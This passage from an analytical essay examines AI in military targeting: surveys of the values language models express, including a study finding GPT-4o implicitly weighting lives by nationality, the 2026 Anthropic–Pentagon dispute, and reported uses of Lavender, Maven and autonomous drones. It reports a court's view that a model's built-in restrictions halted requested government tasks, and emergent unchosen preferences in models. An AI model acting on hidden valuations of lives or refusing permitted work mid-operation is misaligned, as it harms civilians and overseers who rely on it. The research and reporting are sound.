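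The larger omission is identification. Drinkall's menu uses the label "refugee camp", so his test measures whether a model is willing to attack civilians, not whether it can recognise them. Suppose that the army in the imaginary territory passes its list of 46,400 flagged people, all described as fighters, to a language model that never approves a strike on anyone described as a civilian. The model could approve every strike, including 19,400 on civilians, without violating its principles.

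To catch those errors, the model would need the evidence behind each flag. Its testers would need cases in which that evidence is ambiguous but the person's actual status has been independently established. WARBENCH comes closest to providing such cases, because many of its scenarios are insurgencies in which fighters don't wear uniforms. But its judges compare each recommendation with a lawyer's checklist, which doesn't establish whether the man with the rifle was a fighter or a wedding guest.

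## Surveys and audits of whose values models express

A language model that had the evidence behind each flag would still have to weigh it. Two models could agree that a man is probably a fighter and give opposite advice, because one put more weight on the chance of killing a civilian hunter. At least four groups of people shape the model that an army ends up using, so it is hard to test, as it stands, the claim critics often make that the way a system weighs evidence and risks simply reflects the values of whoever built it.

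| Who | How their values could get in | What would show their influence |
|---|---|---|
| People who wrote the training text | The model learns to continue what they wrote | Answers change with the text, or with the language of the question |
| Labellers | Training rewards the answers they rate highly | Answers move towards the labellers' own views after this training |
| The company | It chooses the text, instructs the labellers and writes the principles | Models from different companies answer the same question differently |
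| The customer | It writes the instructions, and may pay for further training | One model answers differently in different configurations |

### American opinion surveys

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. Those models are obsolete, but the study is still a good place to start because it examined models before and after training on human ratings. The researchers took about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, recorded the probability each model gave each answer, and compared the results with the answers of the whole public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people over 65.

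Their score measures how far one set of answers would have to move to match the other:

agreement = 1 − (average distance moved ÷ greatest possible distance)

Suppose a question has four answers running from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the public splits evenly among them. A model that always picks "strongly agree" is on average 1.5 steps from the public's answers, out of a possible three, so its agreement is 0.5. Across all the questions, the gap between the models and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

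Models trained only on text expressed opinions closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Those trained further on human ratings moved towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The later training changed the opinions, but it is unclear whether the labellers or the company caused the change. OpenAI had surveyed some of the labellers for its InstructGPT models in 2022. Of the 19 who replied, nearly nine in ten had a degree, but only about one in six was American. Their education fits the shift, but it is less obvious why labellers in the Philippines or Bangladesh would move a model towards the opinions of wealthy American liberals. The labellers also followed OpenAI's written instructions, so their ratings partly reflected the company's choices.

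The later training also removed disagreement. One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99 per cent, a far more uniform opinion than any large group of Democrats holds. Training can turn a majority view into nearly the only view, as with the program that exaggerated how many cooks were women. Every model poorly represented the views of Mormons, widowed people and people over 65.

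### Political figures in six languages

American surveys cannot show how models from different countries compare. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had nearly twenty models describe some 4,000 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. A model then rated how favourable each description was. The researchers inferred the models' values from which figures they described favourably, without asking them opinion questions.

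Models from different parts of the world assessed the same people differently. American models also differed significantly among themselves over figures associated with progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at users abroad differed from those aimed at users at home. These differences suggest that a model's assessments depend on the company that made it, or at least on where that company works.

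But the same model gave different judgements in different languages. The company, the labellers and the program were the same, so the most likely explanation is that people writing in Arabic, for example, had described these figures differently from people writing in English. An army that tested a model in English and then used it on Arabic intelligence reports might get different judgements from the ones it had approved.

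Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's ideology "appears to reflect the worldview of its creators", but their comparison cannot separate a company's intentions from its circumstances. Chinese regulations have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, so a Chinese model's opinion of a dissident may come from the government rather than the company. A company can also end up with a slanted model because it used whatever text was easiest to collect.

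### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied a question much closer to targeting, namely how models trade the lives of some people against the lives of others. Their method was:

1. They gave a model many pairs of outcomes, each involving some number of people from a particular country, and had it choose the one it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, since models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.
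2. They gave every outcome a number, its utility, so that a larger gap in utility meant that the model chose the better outcome more consistently.
3. For each country they fitted a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives.
4. They calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as a given number from another.

GPT-4o's choices ranked lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. The researchers calculated that these choices implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life.

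This finding fits poorly with the claim that systems reflect their builders' values. OpenAI is an American company, and very probably no one there wanted a model to value Americans a tenth as much as Japanese people. If the result is genuine, the preference emerged from training without anyone choosing it. Mazeika and colleagues call such priorities "unexpected".

The size of the ratio is less reliable than its direction. If two countries' curves have the same slope *a* and their values of *b* differ by *d*, the exchange rate is e raised to the power *d*/*a*. With *d* at 1.15 and *a* at 1, about three lives from one country equal one from the other. If *a* is only 0.5, the ratio is about ten. A low slope means that the model's choices hardly respond to the number of lives at stake, so a large exchange rate can result from this insensitivity as well as from strong prejudice.

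Even so, a bias of this kind could matter a great deal in targeting. Suppose a model treats killing a civilian of one nationality as nine times as bad as missing a fighter. It would then favour attacking only when the probability that the target is a fighter exceeds 0.9. If it valued civilians of another nationality a tenth as much, that threshold would fall to about 0.47, and it would favour attacking some people who were more likely than not to be civilians. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o's survey answers carry over to decisions like this, but the law of war protects civilians of every nationality equally, so an army would have good reason to check.

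### Do the questions create the answers?

Some researchers doubt that models have stable values for a survey to find. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed that models' answers to a well-known political questionnaire changed when the models had to pick from the listed options, and when the wording changed slightly. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in tests of models' cultural values, and warned that a narrow choice of experiments can mislead.

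Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier studies for ignoring half a century of political science, which treats ideology as a pattern of positions rather than a distance from a neutral point. A model that took extreme left-wing positions on half the questions and extreme right-wing positions on the rest would have a moderate average, but a commander who asked it about one subject would get an extreme answer.

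Mazeika and colleagues, however, repeated their test with different wordings, option labels and languages, and got broadly similar utilities. Larger models were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, which is hard to explain if the answers were noise. A model with no preference between two nationalities should also choose each about half the time once the researchers average over both orders of the options. A steady departure from half therefore needs some explanation, although it could come from a habit of answering such quizzes that wouldn't affect the model's conduct.

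The 2026 tests by Chupilkin and by Jensen and colleagues suggest that both sides are partly right. Adding one sentence, or changing the country that the model advised, shifted the answers a good deal, though some models were much steadier than others. So models may have some stable preferences, but their answers also depend on the situation described in the prompt, which the customer writes. A single figure for "the values of GPT-4o" doesn't show this dependence. An army needs a figure for the model in the configuration, language and kind of task in which it will be used.

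### People disagree about whom to spare

A company that wanted to avoid imposing its own values might try to give a model "human values" instead. The largest attempt to find out what these are for life-and-death decisions was an online game about driverless cars, described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Players saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose who should die. The scenarios varied nine features, including the number of people in danger, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The game collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

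Most players spared people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Players spared younger characters roughly three times as often as older ones.

The strength of these preferences varied by region. Awad and colleagues sorted countries into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. In a mostly Asian and Middle Eastern cluster that included Japan and Saudi Arabia, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker than elsewhere. In a mostly Latin American cluster, players had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A car that followed the world average would therefore act against common opinion in many places.

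There are good reasons not to turn these answers into policy. The players were volunteers with internet access, many of them young men with a college education, and the researchers did not present them as a representative sample. The game also made players choose one group over the other. When *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added the option of treating both groups equally, most people took it for features such as sex. A popular preference can also be wrong. A German government commission had already ruled in 2017 that cars must not choose between people by age or sex, regardless of public opinion.

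The law has settled some of these questions for targeting. Article 51 protects old and young civilians equally, and a poll favouring the young could not change that. But the law leaves open how heavily to weigh mistakenly attacking a civilian against failing to identify a fighter, and a government might want to ask the public about this.

Even then, the answer would depend on how somebody combined the replies. Suppose half the public thinks that killing a civilian is twice as bad as letting a fighter escape, and the other half thinks it is 98 times as bad. Averaging the ratios gives 50, which implies a threshold of 0.98. Averaging the two halves' thresholds, 0.67 and 0.99, gives 0.83. A man with a 0.9 probability of being a fighter would be a target under the second method but not the first, although the opinions are identical. Somebody must also decide whom to poll. Escaped fighters would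 endanger the army's own citizens, but mistakes would harm the people living under the drones, whom few governments would think of asking.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

In 2026 a company and its most powerful customer fought publicly over who should set a model's limits. The US defence department had given contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Defense One (2026) reported that a strategy the department issued in January 2026 required its AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". The same strategy ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". That truthfulness standard may work for a question such as whether a man is carrying a rifle, but it doesn't help decide how many escaped fighters are as bad as one dead civilian, because no fact settles that.

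The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic had reportedly asked how the military was using the model, and officials worried that the company might try to block operations it disliked. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

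Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February, which is its fullest account of them (Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He objected to domestic surveillance mainly on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly on practical grounds, writing that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that proper safeguards did not yet exist. He said the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability.

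The department denied wanting what Anthropic refused to provide. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to Common Dreams. Both sides could have been sincere, because they were using different definitions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested at the time that the dispute could rest on this difference. Amodei used "fully autonomous" to mean weapons that select and attack targets with no person in the loop. Under the department's directive, a commander who studies the area and decides to launch such a weapon has exercised human judgement, even if the weapon then picks its own targets, so the weapon has "human involvement" in Parnell's sense.

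On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

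The majority's reasoning went beyond the contract. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the court observed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The judges took seriously the risk that an overly restricted model could stop working mid-operation. They also held that the president and the secretary, not a supplier, should balance such risks.

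So the company's limits were both in its contract and in the model's training, and a new contract would have removed only those in the old one. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, argues that Anthropic would have had to create new Claude models to give the Pentagon what it wanted. The department could in principle ask any supplier to do the same. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September the department was already making early use of "military-tuned" models.

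Each side has a reasonable argument, but about a different question. Amodei's claim about reliability fits the failures of Mythos 5 and of the models in WARBENCH, though neither test involved an actual weapon, and the department is not publicly known to have put Claude or any comparable model in one. The department's argument is about authority, so better test results would not resolve it. Unlike a software company, an elected government answers to voters for how it fights. But a government's authority to choose a weapon doesn't make the weapon reliable, and Article 57 still requires the government to take precautions.

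Other companies set different limits. xAI agreed to impose no restrictions. OpenAI announced a ban on autonomous weapons in its own agreement, but Lawfare points out that the published wording applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This leaves much of the limit to the department, which can rewrite its own policy, although it must tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive on autonomous weapons.

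In October Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others, and that this had no effect on operations. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports him saying that users building applications choose which model to use. Palantir sells the system that Claude had been part of, so Sankar had an interest in saying that the change went smoothly. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

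The dispute was about which uses to permit, so it is little evidence of how well Claude or its replacements can tell a fighter from a civilian. It does show that one company has limited influence when its customer can buy from several others, since Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons but could not stop the customer from using another company's model in them.

### Which version of the claim the evidence supports

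The evidence is mostly against the claim that "systems reflect their builders' values" if it means that a model holds the opinions of the company that made it. GPT-4o ranks nationalities in an order that an American company would not have chosen, and a single model can judge the same politician differently in two languages. The claim is also wrong if it means that the whole system reflects one group's values. Training text, ratings, company policy and customers' instructions all affect the answers, and training can add preferences that none of the people behind them hold.

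The weaker claim that people's choices at each stage change what a model expresses, often by a large and measurable amount, is well supported. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change one thing at a time, such as when Tice and colleagues added stories of well-behaved AI to the training text. The audits are weaker evidence about causes, since companies and countries differ in many ways at once, but they show that models people actually use also differ in what they express.

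This makes the army more responsible than the usual form of the claim suggests. An army may have little say over the text a model first learned from, but it chooses the supplier, writes the instructions, decides on any further training and sets the threshold. If its commanders accept too high a risk of killing civilians, a model whose maker gave it good values may do little to stop them, because they can give it different instructions or replace it.

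## Records of targeting systems used in war

Armies fighting in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine have had to choose suppliers, thresholds and instructions, and some of the results are public. As far as anyone has reported, nobody outside the armies and their contractors has examined the targeting systems. The evidence consists of official statements, leaked material, testimony from mostly anonymous soldiers, and the wreckage of weapons.

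### Lavender and The Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli army acknowledges using two data tools in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects that may have a military use. Lavender holds information about people, but nearly everything else about it is disputed.

The main account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war, all of them anonymous. They described this procedure for suspected junior members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad:

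1. The army gave Lavender data on known members of the two groups' military wings. The program learned their characteristics and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants.
2. Officers set a threshold. People above it became potential targets, as many as 37,000 of them at the peak.
3. An officer checked that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the army believed there were no women in the military wings. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.
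4. Tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when the man entered his family's home.
5. An officer compared the expected number of civilian deaths with a fixed limit. If the number was low enough, aircraft bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb.

The officers' accounts are not entirely consistent. Some said the army began accepting Lavender's lists without independent checks about two weeks into the war, while another said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only the first week or two.

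### What the army says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian in April 2024 that it used no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. In a longer statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that a human analyst must identify every target, an authorised officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. Its procedures forbid analysts to rely on Lavender or The Gospel alone.

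The army's denial that any system makes predictions is hard to reconcile with a lecture that one of its own commanders gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides of the lecture. The speaker, who ran the data science and AI centre of the intelligence unit 8200, described a program that learned the features of known Hamas members, then rated and ranked other people by their similarity to them. He said that the army then set a threshold, that it had used the program in May 2021 to find commanders of missile squads, and that people made the final decisions. This is better evidence than anonymous testimony, since the speaker was proud of the system and Israeli media covered the lecture at the time. But the magazine does not quote him naming Lavender, which its sources said the army had developed for the current war, so he may have been describing an earlier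 program.

The two sides disagree more about whether units followed the rules than about the rules themselves. The New York Times interviewed more than a hundred people, and three officers said that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. The army replied (IDF, 2025) that it was "currently unaware" of such cases, that they would breach its protocols, and that it could not examine claims from unidentified people. The three accounts can't be used to estimate how common the practice was, because many of those interviewed may never have worked with Lavender. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

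Human Rights Watch reports in *Gaza* that it could not document when and where the army used these tools, or how far the army combined them with other intelligence. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 people were attacked by the army, how many of them were fighters, or how often an analyst rejected a name.

### What "90 per cent accurate" could mean

According to the officers, the army approved the wide use of Lavender after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. This figure seems to be the precision, the share of flagged people who really belonged to the category. It can't mean that Lavender flagged 10 per cent of civilians, because Gaza had 2.3 million people and the list would then have included more than 200,000 civilians.

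On this reading, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. But that figure depends on what counted as correct, which is unclear. In one passage the magazine says the check was for "affiliation with Hamas", while in another it treats people outside the military wing as errors. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil defence workers, who were affiliated with it but were generally civilians. If one in six of the "correct" cases was such an employee, only 75 per cent of the people marked were fighters.

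The figure also applies only to the threshold at which the staff drew the sample. One officer said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran short of targets. If 20,000 people were above the original threshold, 90 per cent of them fighters, and lowering it added 17,000 more, 60 per cent of them fighters, then 76 per cent of the people on the whole list would be fighters, but the army could still quote the result of its original test.

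With 300 people in the sample, chance alone would make the result uncertain by only about 3.5 percentage points either way. A more serious problem is that the checkers may have relied on the same intelligence files as the program. If so, they would have repeated its mistakes.

Even when an entry on the list was correct, the army could kill the wrong person. One officer said most of the mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to his son, an older brother or someone else, and the army then bombed whoever had it. A reviewer checking names would have recorded such a target as correctly identified.

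### Which failures were in the data

Wolf treats the reports about Lavender as an illustration because their accuracy is uncertain. He divides targeting into stages, from deciding which class of people an army may lawfully attack to locating a member of that class, and argues that an attacker must take precautions at each stage. Dividing the officers' account into similar stages shows how much of the alleged harm better data could have prevented.

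| Decision | What the officers described | What the army says | What would have reduced the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Training data included civil defence workers | The army regularly updates and verifies the data | Correct labels |
| Threshold | Officers lowered it when targets ran short | Its tools do not select targets | A higher threshold |
| Review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target was male | An analyst examines every target independently | More time and more evidence |
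| Permitted civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for each junior member | A commander assesses each strike individually | A lower limit |

Only the choice of labels is a fault in the training data. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He thought this made the program more likely to flag other civilians who communicated in similar ways. His explanation fits experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which models copied mistakes they could predict from their inputs.

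Lowering the threshold could make a target of a man previously classed as a civilian, even if neither the program nor his conduct had changed. The officer who described the lower threshold said that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers, and that he thought it a shame to waste bombs on them.

The review he described could catch a woman whom Lavender had flagged by mistake, but not a man. It would also miss the son who was carrying his father's phone. That mistake also came from bad data, but in an outdated phone record rather than in the training labels. A reviewer with enough time might have found out who was speaking.

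If the officers' account is accurate, the limit on civilian deaths probably mattered most. One officer gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If the program identified 90 per cent of targets correctly, 100 such strikes would kill 1,010 civilians: ten misidentified men and 1,000 people in the houses with the targets. A perfect classifier would prevent the ten mistaken strikes, but 900 civilians would still die. With the original classifier and a rule against bombing any house with other civilians inside, at most ten would die. The officer's example isn't an average, but the result would be similar for any household of several people.

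The army denies giving commanders general permission to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. In its 2025 reply, it says that the expected number of casualties can determine how senior the approving commander must be, but that the commander must still weigh each strike individually. It concedes that in some phases of the war officers lacked the time or resources to use certain methods of estimating civilian casualties.

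Those estimates could also be wrong. Human Rights Watch (2024) warns that phone mast data locate phones imprecisely and became less reliable when Israel cut Gaza's power lines and people could not charge their phones. A commander who relied on the count might conclude that a full neighbourhood was nearly empty.

The magazine cites United Nations figures that are consistent with frequent strikes on homes. In the first month of the war, 6,120 of the dead belonged to 1,340 families. The figures do not show which strikes began with a person Lavender had flagged, or how many of the homes had a fighter inside.

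### How did Lavender learn?

The most detailed technical account comes from Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, and Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, whose June 2026 paper *Automating civilian harm* argues that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Rehak lists the kinds of data he believes Lavender combines, including phone locations, payments, video surveillance and family relations, and credits journalists for this information. He therefore infers from press reports that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning. An article for West Point's Lieber Institute, also relying on media reports, instead describes supervised learning from labelled data.

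The difference affects what a score means, since positive-unlabelled scores need a correction before anyone can read them as probabilities. Woodcock describes the score as the probability of membership in a militant group or closeness to one, but a fighter's mother may be as close to him as anyone without being a member. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two a score of 80 measured without the program or its documentation.

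Rehak (2026) goes further in a conference abstract, calling civilian harm the actual goal of such systems. The learning method cannot establish this, because an army could use the same method to decide whom to investigate. Evidence of a goal has to come from orders, limits and conduct.

### The disclosures of September and November 2026

*NAZA*, a documentary about the war in Gaza named after the Israeli army's acronym for collateral damage, opened at the Venice film festival on 10 September 2026. The directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write in *‘NAZA’* that they spent three years interviewing 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. According to the Reuters report *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026), officers described an AI-assisted system that drew on thousands of hacked phones. They said that a child's phone picking up the words "daddy's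 home" would be enough to trigger an air strike.

One officer in the film recalls hundreds of cases in which he knew that a family was at home, because he could hear a television or a crying baby, and cleared the strike anyway. If this is true, a more accurate classifier would not have saved these people, because he already knew that they were civilians. Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional. Israel says that it goes to great lengths to avoid harming civilians and that Hamas uses them as human shields, which Hamas denies.

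The sharpest factual dispute is over the film's claim that the army once accepted 500 expected civilian deaths in order to kill one high-profile target. Manning (2026) reports in *A genocide from the inside* that the Israeli government has repeatedly disputed that figure and that Israel has answered the film with a ten-page document. In 2025 the army had already said it never authorised an attack that sought only to kill a single Hamas commander and was expected to endanger more than 100 people. The word "only" means this denial may not cover attacks that also had other targets. The army also said it had attacked senior figures who were with other militants in important military sites, despite the possibility of multiple casualties.

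The 24 witnesses may include some of the six from 2024, so the two investigations may have fewer than 30 witnesses in total. Abraham worked on both, and he and Szor say they had already published some of the film's testimony as articles.

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By the 35th day, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that AI made up the shortfall in targets, and that greater precision in each strike can make an army willing to carry out many more.

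According to the Belgian research institute GRIP (2025), The Gospel could produce up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts used to find about 50 a year. But GRIP also cautions that nobody can know whether the destruction would have been the same without AI. A government that wanted 5,000 strikes could have lowered its standards for human analysts instead of using AI.

### Maven and the school in Minab

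The American military's main targeting platform is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to help analysts get through drone footage. It now combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets, and it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Foreign Policy in Focus. Claude, running within Maven, helped process classified intelligence, suggest coordinates and rank targets. Anthropic refused to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons, but that refusal did not rule out decision support like this.

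On 28 February 2026, American forces bombed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian authorities have given figures from 155 to more than 175. The school stood next to a military compound. It had a public website with photographs of its pupils and was visible in satellite images.

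The Pentagon had still not released a final conclusion by September. The claims now in circulation rest on very different evidence:

| Claim about the strike | Basis |
|---|---|
| American forces were probably responsible | An initial US military inquiry |
| Outdated data led planners to mistake the school for a military base | Internal US investigations, as the New York Times reported them |
| Analysts knew that relevant parts of the target database were out of date | Press reports and a former intelligence analyst |
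| The technology did not cause the mistake | The same internal investigations |
| An AI system selected or ranked the school as a target | No public evidence |

The analyst, who used to work for the Defense Intelligence Agency, spoke in a Sky documentary. According to Woodcock and Dorsey's summary, he said the agency's rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but many records went unreviewed for longer. He also said that staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and that their superiors knew and accepted this. If his account is right, the mistake could plausibly have happened without AI, since planners working from a printed list could have made it too.

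According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the internal report blamed a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". The blog objects that human error cannot be neatly separated from the systems that shape how people handle intelligence. Woodcock and Dorsey likewise argue that AI could have contributed without creating the faulty record, because it can turn old records into targets so quickly that nobody checks them. They cite reports that American forces struck about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of recent operations, and that Grok, xAI's model, generated 2,000 of them.

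That is about one target every 70 seconds. Many teams were working at once, so this figure can't be used to work out how long anyone spent on the school. The argument about speed is reasonable as a warning, but it applies to Minab only if the entry passed through an AI system and planners would have checked it had they been less rushed. Neither is publicly known. A program that compared target records with public websites and recent satellite images might even have helped by flagging the school for review.

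Figures about Maven also change as people repeat them. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Lieber Institute, May 2026) attributes to the American command in the region a claim that it was already generating 1,000 targets an hour. In July, Woodcock and Dorsey described that rate as a future ambition. Dorsey and Moffett also ask why, if these systems are so precise, about 1,700 civilians reportedly died in Iran. The question is fair, but the death toll depends on the number of strikes as well as their accuracy. Maven also supported nearly all the American strikes in the campaign, so there are almost none without it for comparison.

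### Can the systems recognise a red cross?

The Geneva Conventions and their protocols protect medical staff and others who display the red cross, red crescent or red crystal. Detecting these emblems is a matter of object recognition, so it should be one of the easier parts of distinction to automate. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that armies have neglected it. According to the article, developers train targeting systems mainly on threats, using footage from counter-terrorism campaigns and the war in Ukraine. Protected emblems and the logos of aid organisations "appear to be absent" from the training data or count as background, and testers do not check whether systems recognise them. The US Defense Department does not specifically require systems to do so.

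The claim about training data is an inference, since the data are not public. The missing requirement is easier to verify, and it matters because aid workers can resemble soldiers in the features a system measures. They travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use radios heavily and talk regularly to armed groups to avoid being attacked.

The article proposes a pass-or-fail test in which a system must not recommend a strike where a protected emblem is present. Fighters might misuse the emblems, which is illegal, and many aid groups use logos that the Conventions do not cover. The test could address misuse by requiring the system to send suspicious cases to a person instead of approving or permanently blocking the strike. Logos are harder to handle because the system would need an up-to-date list of the organisations working in each area.

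The examples in the article are weaker than the proposal. In November 2023 an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and three granddaughters in southern Lebanon after the family had loaded water jugs into a car. An American drone crew had made a similar mistake in Kabul in 2021. According to the article, software may have matched both scenes to a pattern for car bombs, but it is impossible to know how the armies selected these targets. Emblem recognition would not have helped the family in Lebanon, who displayed no emblem, and there is no report that the school in Minab displayed one.

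### Drones that attacked without a human choosing the target

Lavender and Maven supply information to people, but autonomous weapon systems in Ukraine have reportedly killed without anyone selecting the individual target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes two cases in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* and links to the original reporting.

The earlier case took place near Bakhmut about two years before he wrote. It became public through New Scientist and Ars Technica, which called it a one-time test. Ten Ukrainian drones flew into an area that people had selected and killed at least two Russian soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets, and added, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". He is in a position to know, but he also has an interest in making drones sound effective.

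If his description is right, the attack shows that such weapons can find and kill people, but not that they can tell soldiers from civilians. Whoever chose the area may have done all the distinguishing by picking a place where only soldiers were likely to be. Nothing in the account indicates whether the drones would have spared a farmer or a surrendering soldier.

The other case is a Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which the New York Times reported on 24 August. The operators had programmed a drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering, killing three civilians. A forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Physical evidence makes the drone's autonomy more certain here than at Bakhmut, although it does not show what the software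 detected just before the crash.

In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, Gault (2026) links to the same New York Times report when he writes that Russian drones are "deciding which humans to kill". That does not match Castellanos-Jankiewicz's account, in which the drone was looking for fuel tanks and hit something on the way. The people died because of a flying error and because the operators had sent an experimental weapon to a petrol station with civilians nearby, not because a classifier mistook civilians for soldiers.

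Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks existing law handles such deaths badly, because the operators selected a category of target rather than a specific victim, and because jamming can make it impossible to find out afterwards what a drone detected. Wood thinks the law can still judge the operators by what they did before launch: whether the tanks were a military objective, whether they had tested the drone around buildings, and whether they knew who was nearby. Investigators could answer those questions without reading the drone's memory, but they would need access to the Russian unit.

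### What outsiders can learn from such cases

A single well-documented case can refute a general claim. If the account from Bakhmut is true, killing without human selection has already happened. One confirmed strike on a man whom nobody had checked would show that the Israeli army's rule about independent examination did not always work. Testimony is also often the only way to learn about procedures that no army would advertise, such as checking a target's sex.

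Journalists' reports of mistaken strikes cannot establish a targeting system's error rate, because outsiders seldom know how many strikes the system contributed to. Ten known mistakes would be a terrible record in 50 strikes but a far better one in 15,000. The known cases are also not a random sample. Reporters are more likely to learn of a strike on a school than of a man killed alone because of a wrong phone number, whom the army may count as a dead militant.

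Retelling can damage the evidence further. Gault writes that the IDF told journalists it had not thoroughly vetted Lavender's lists, and links to the 2024 investigation. There, the admission came from anonymous officers, and the army's spokesperson denied it. Meyer (2024) was more careful, noting in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts.

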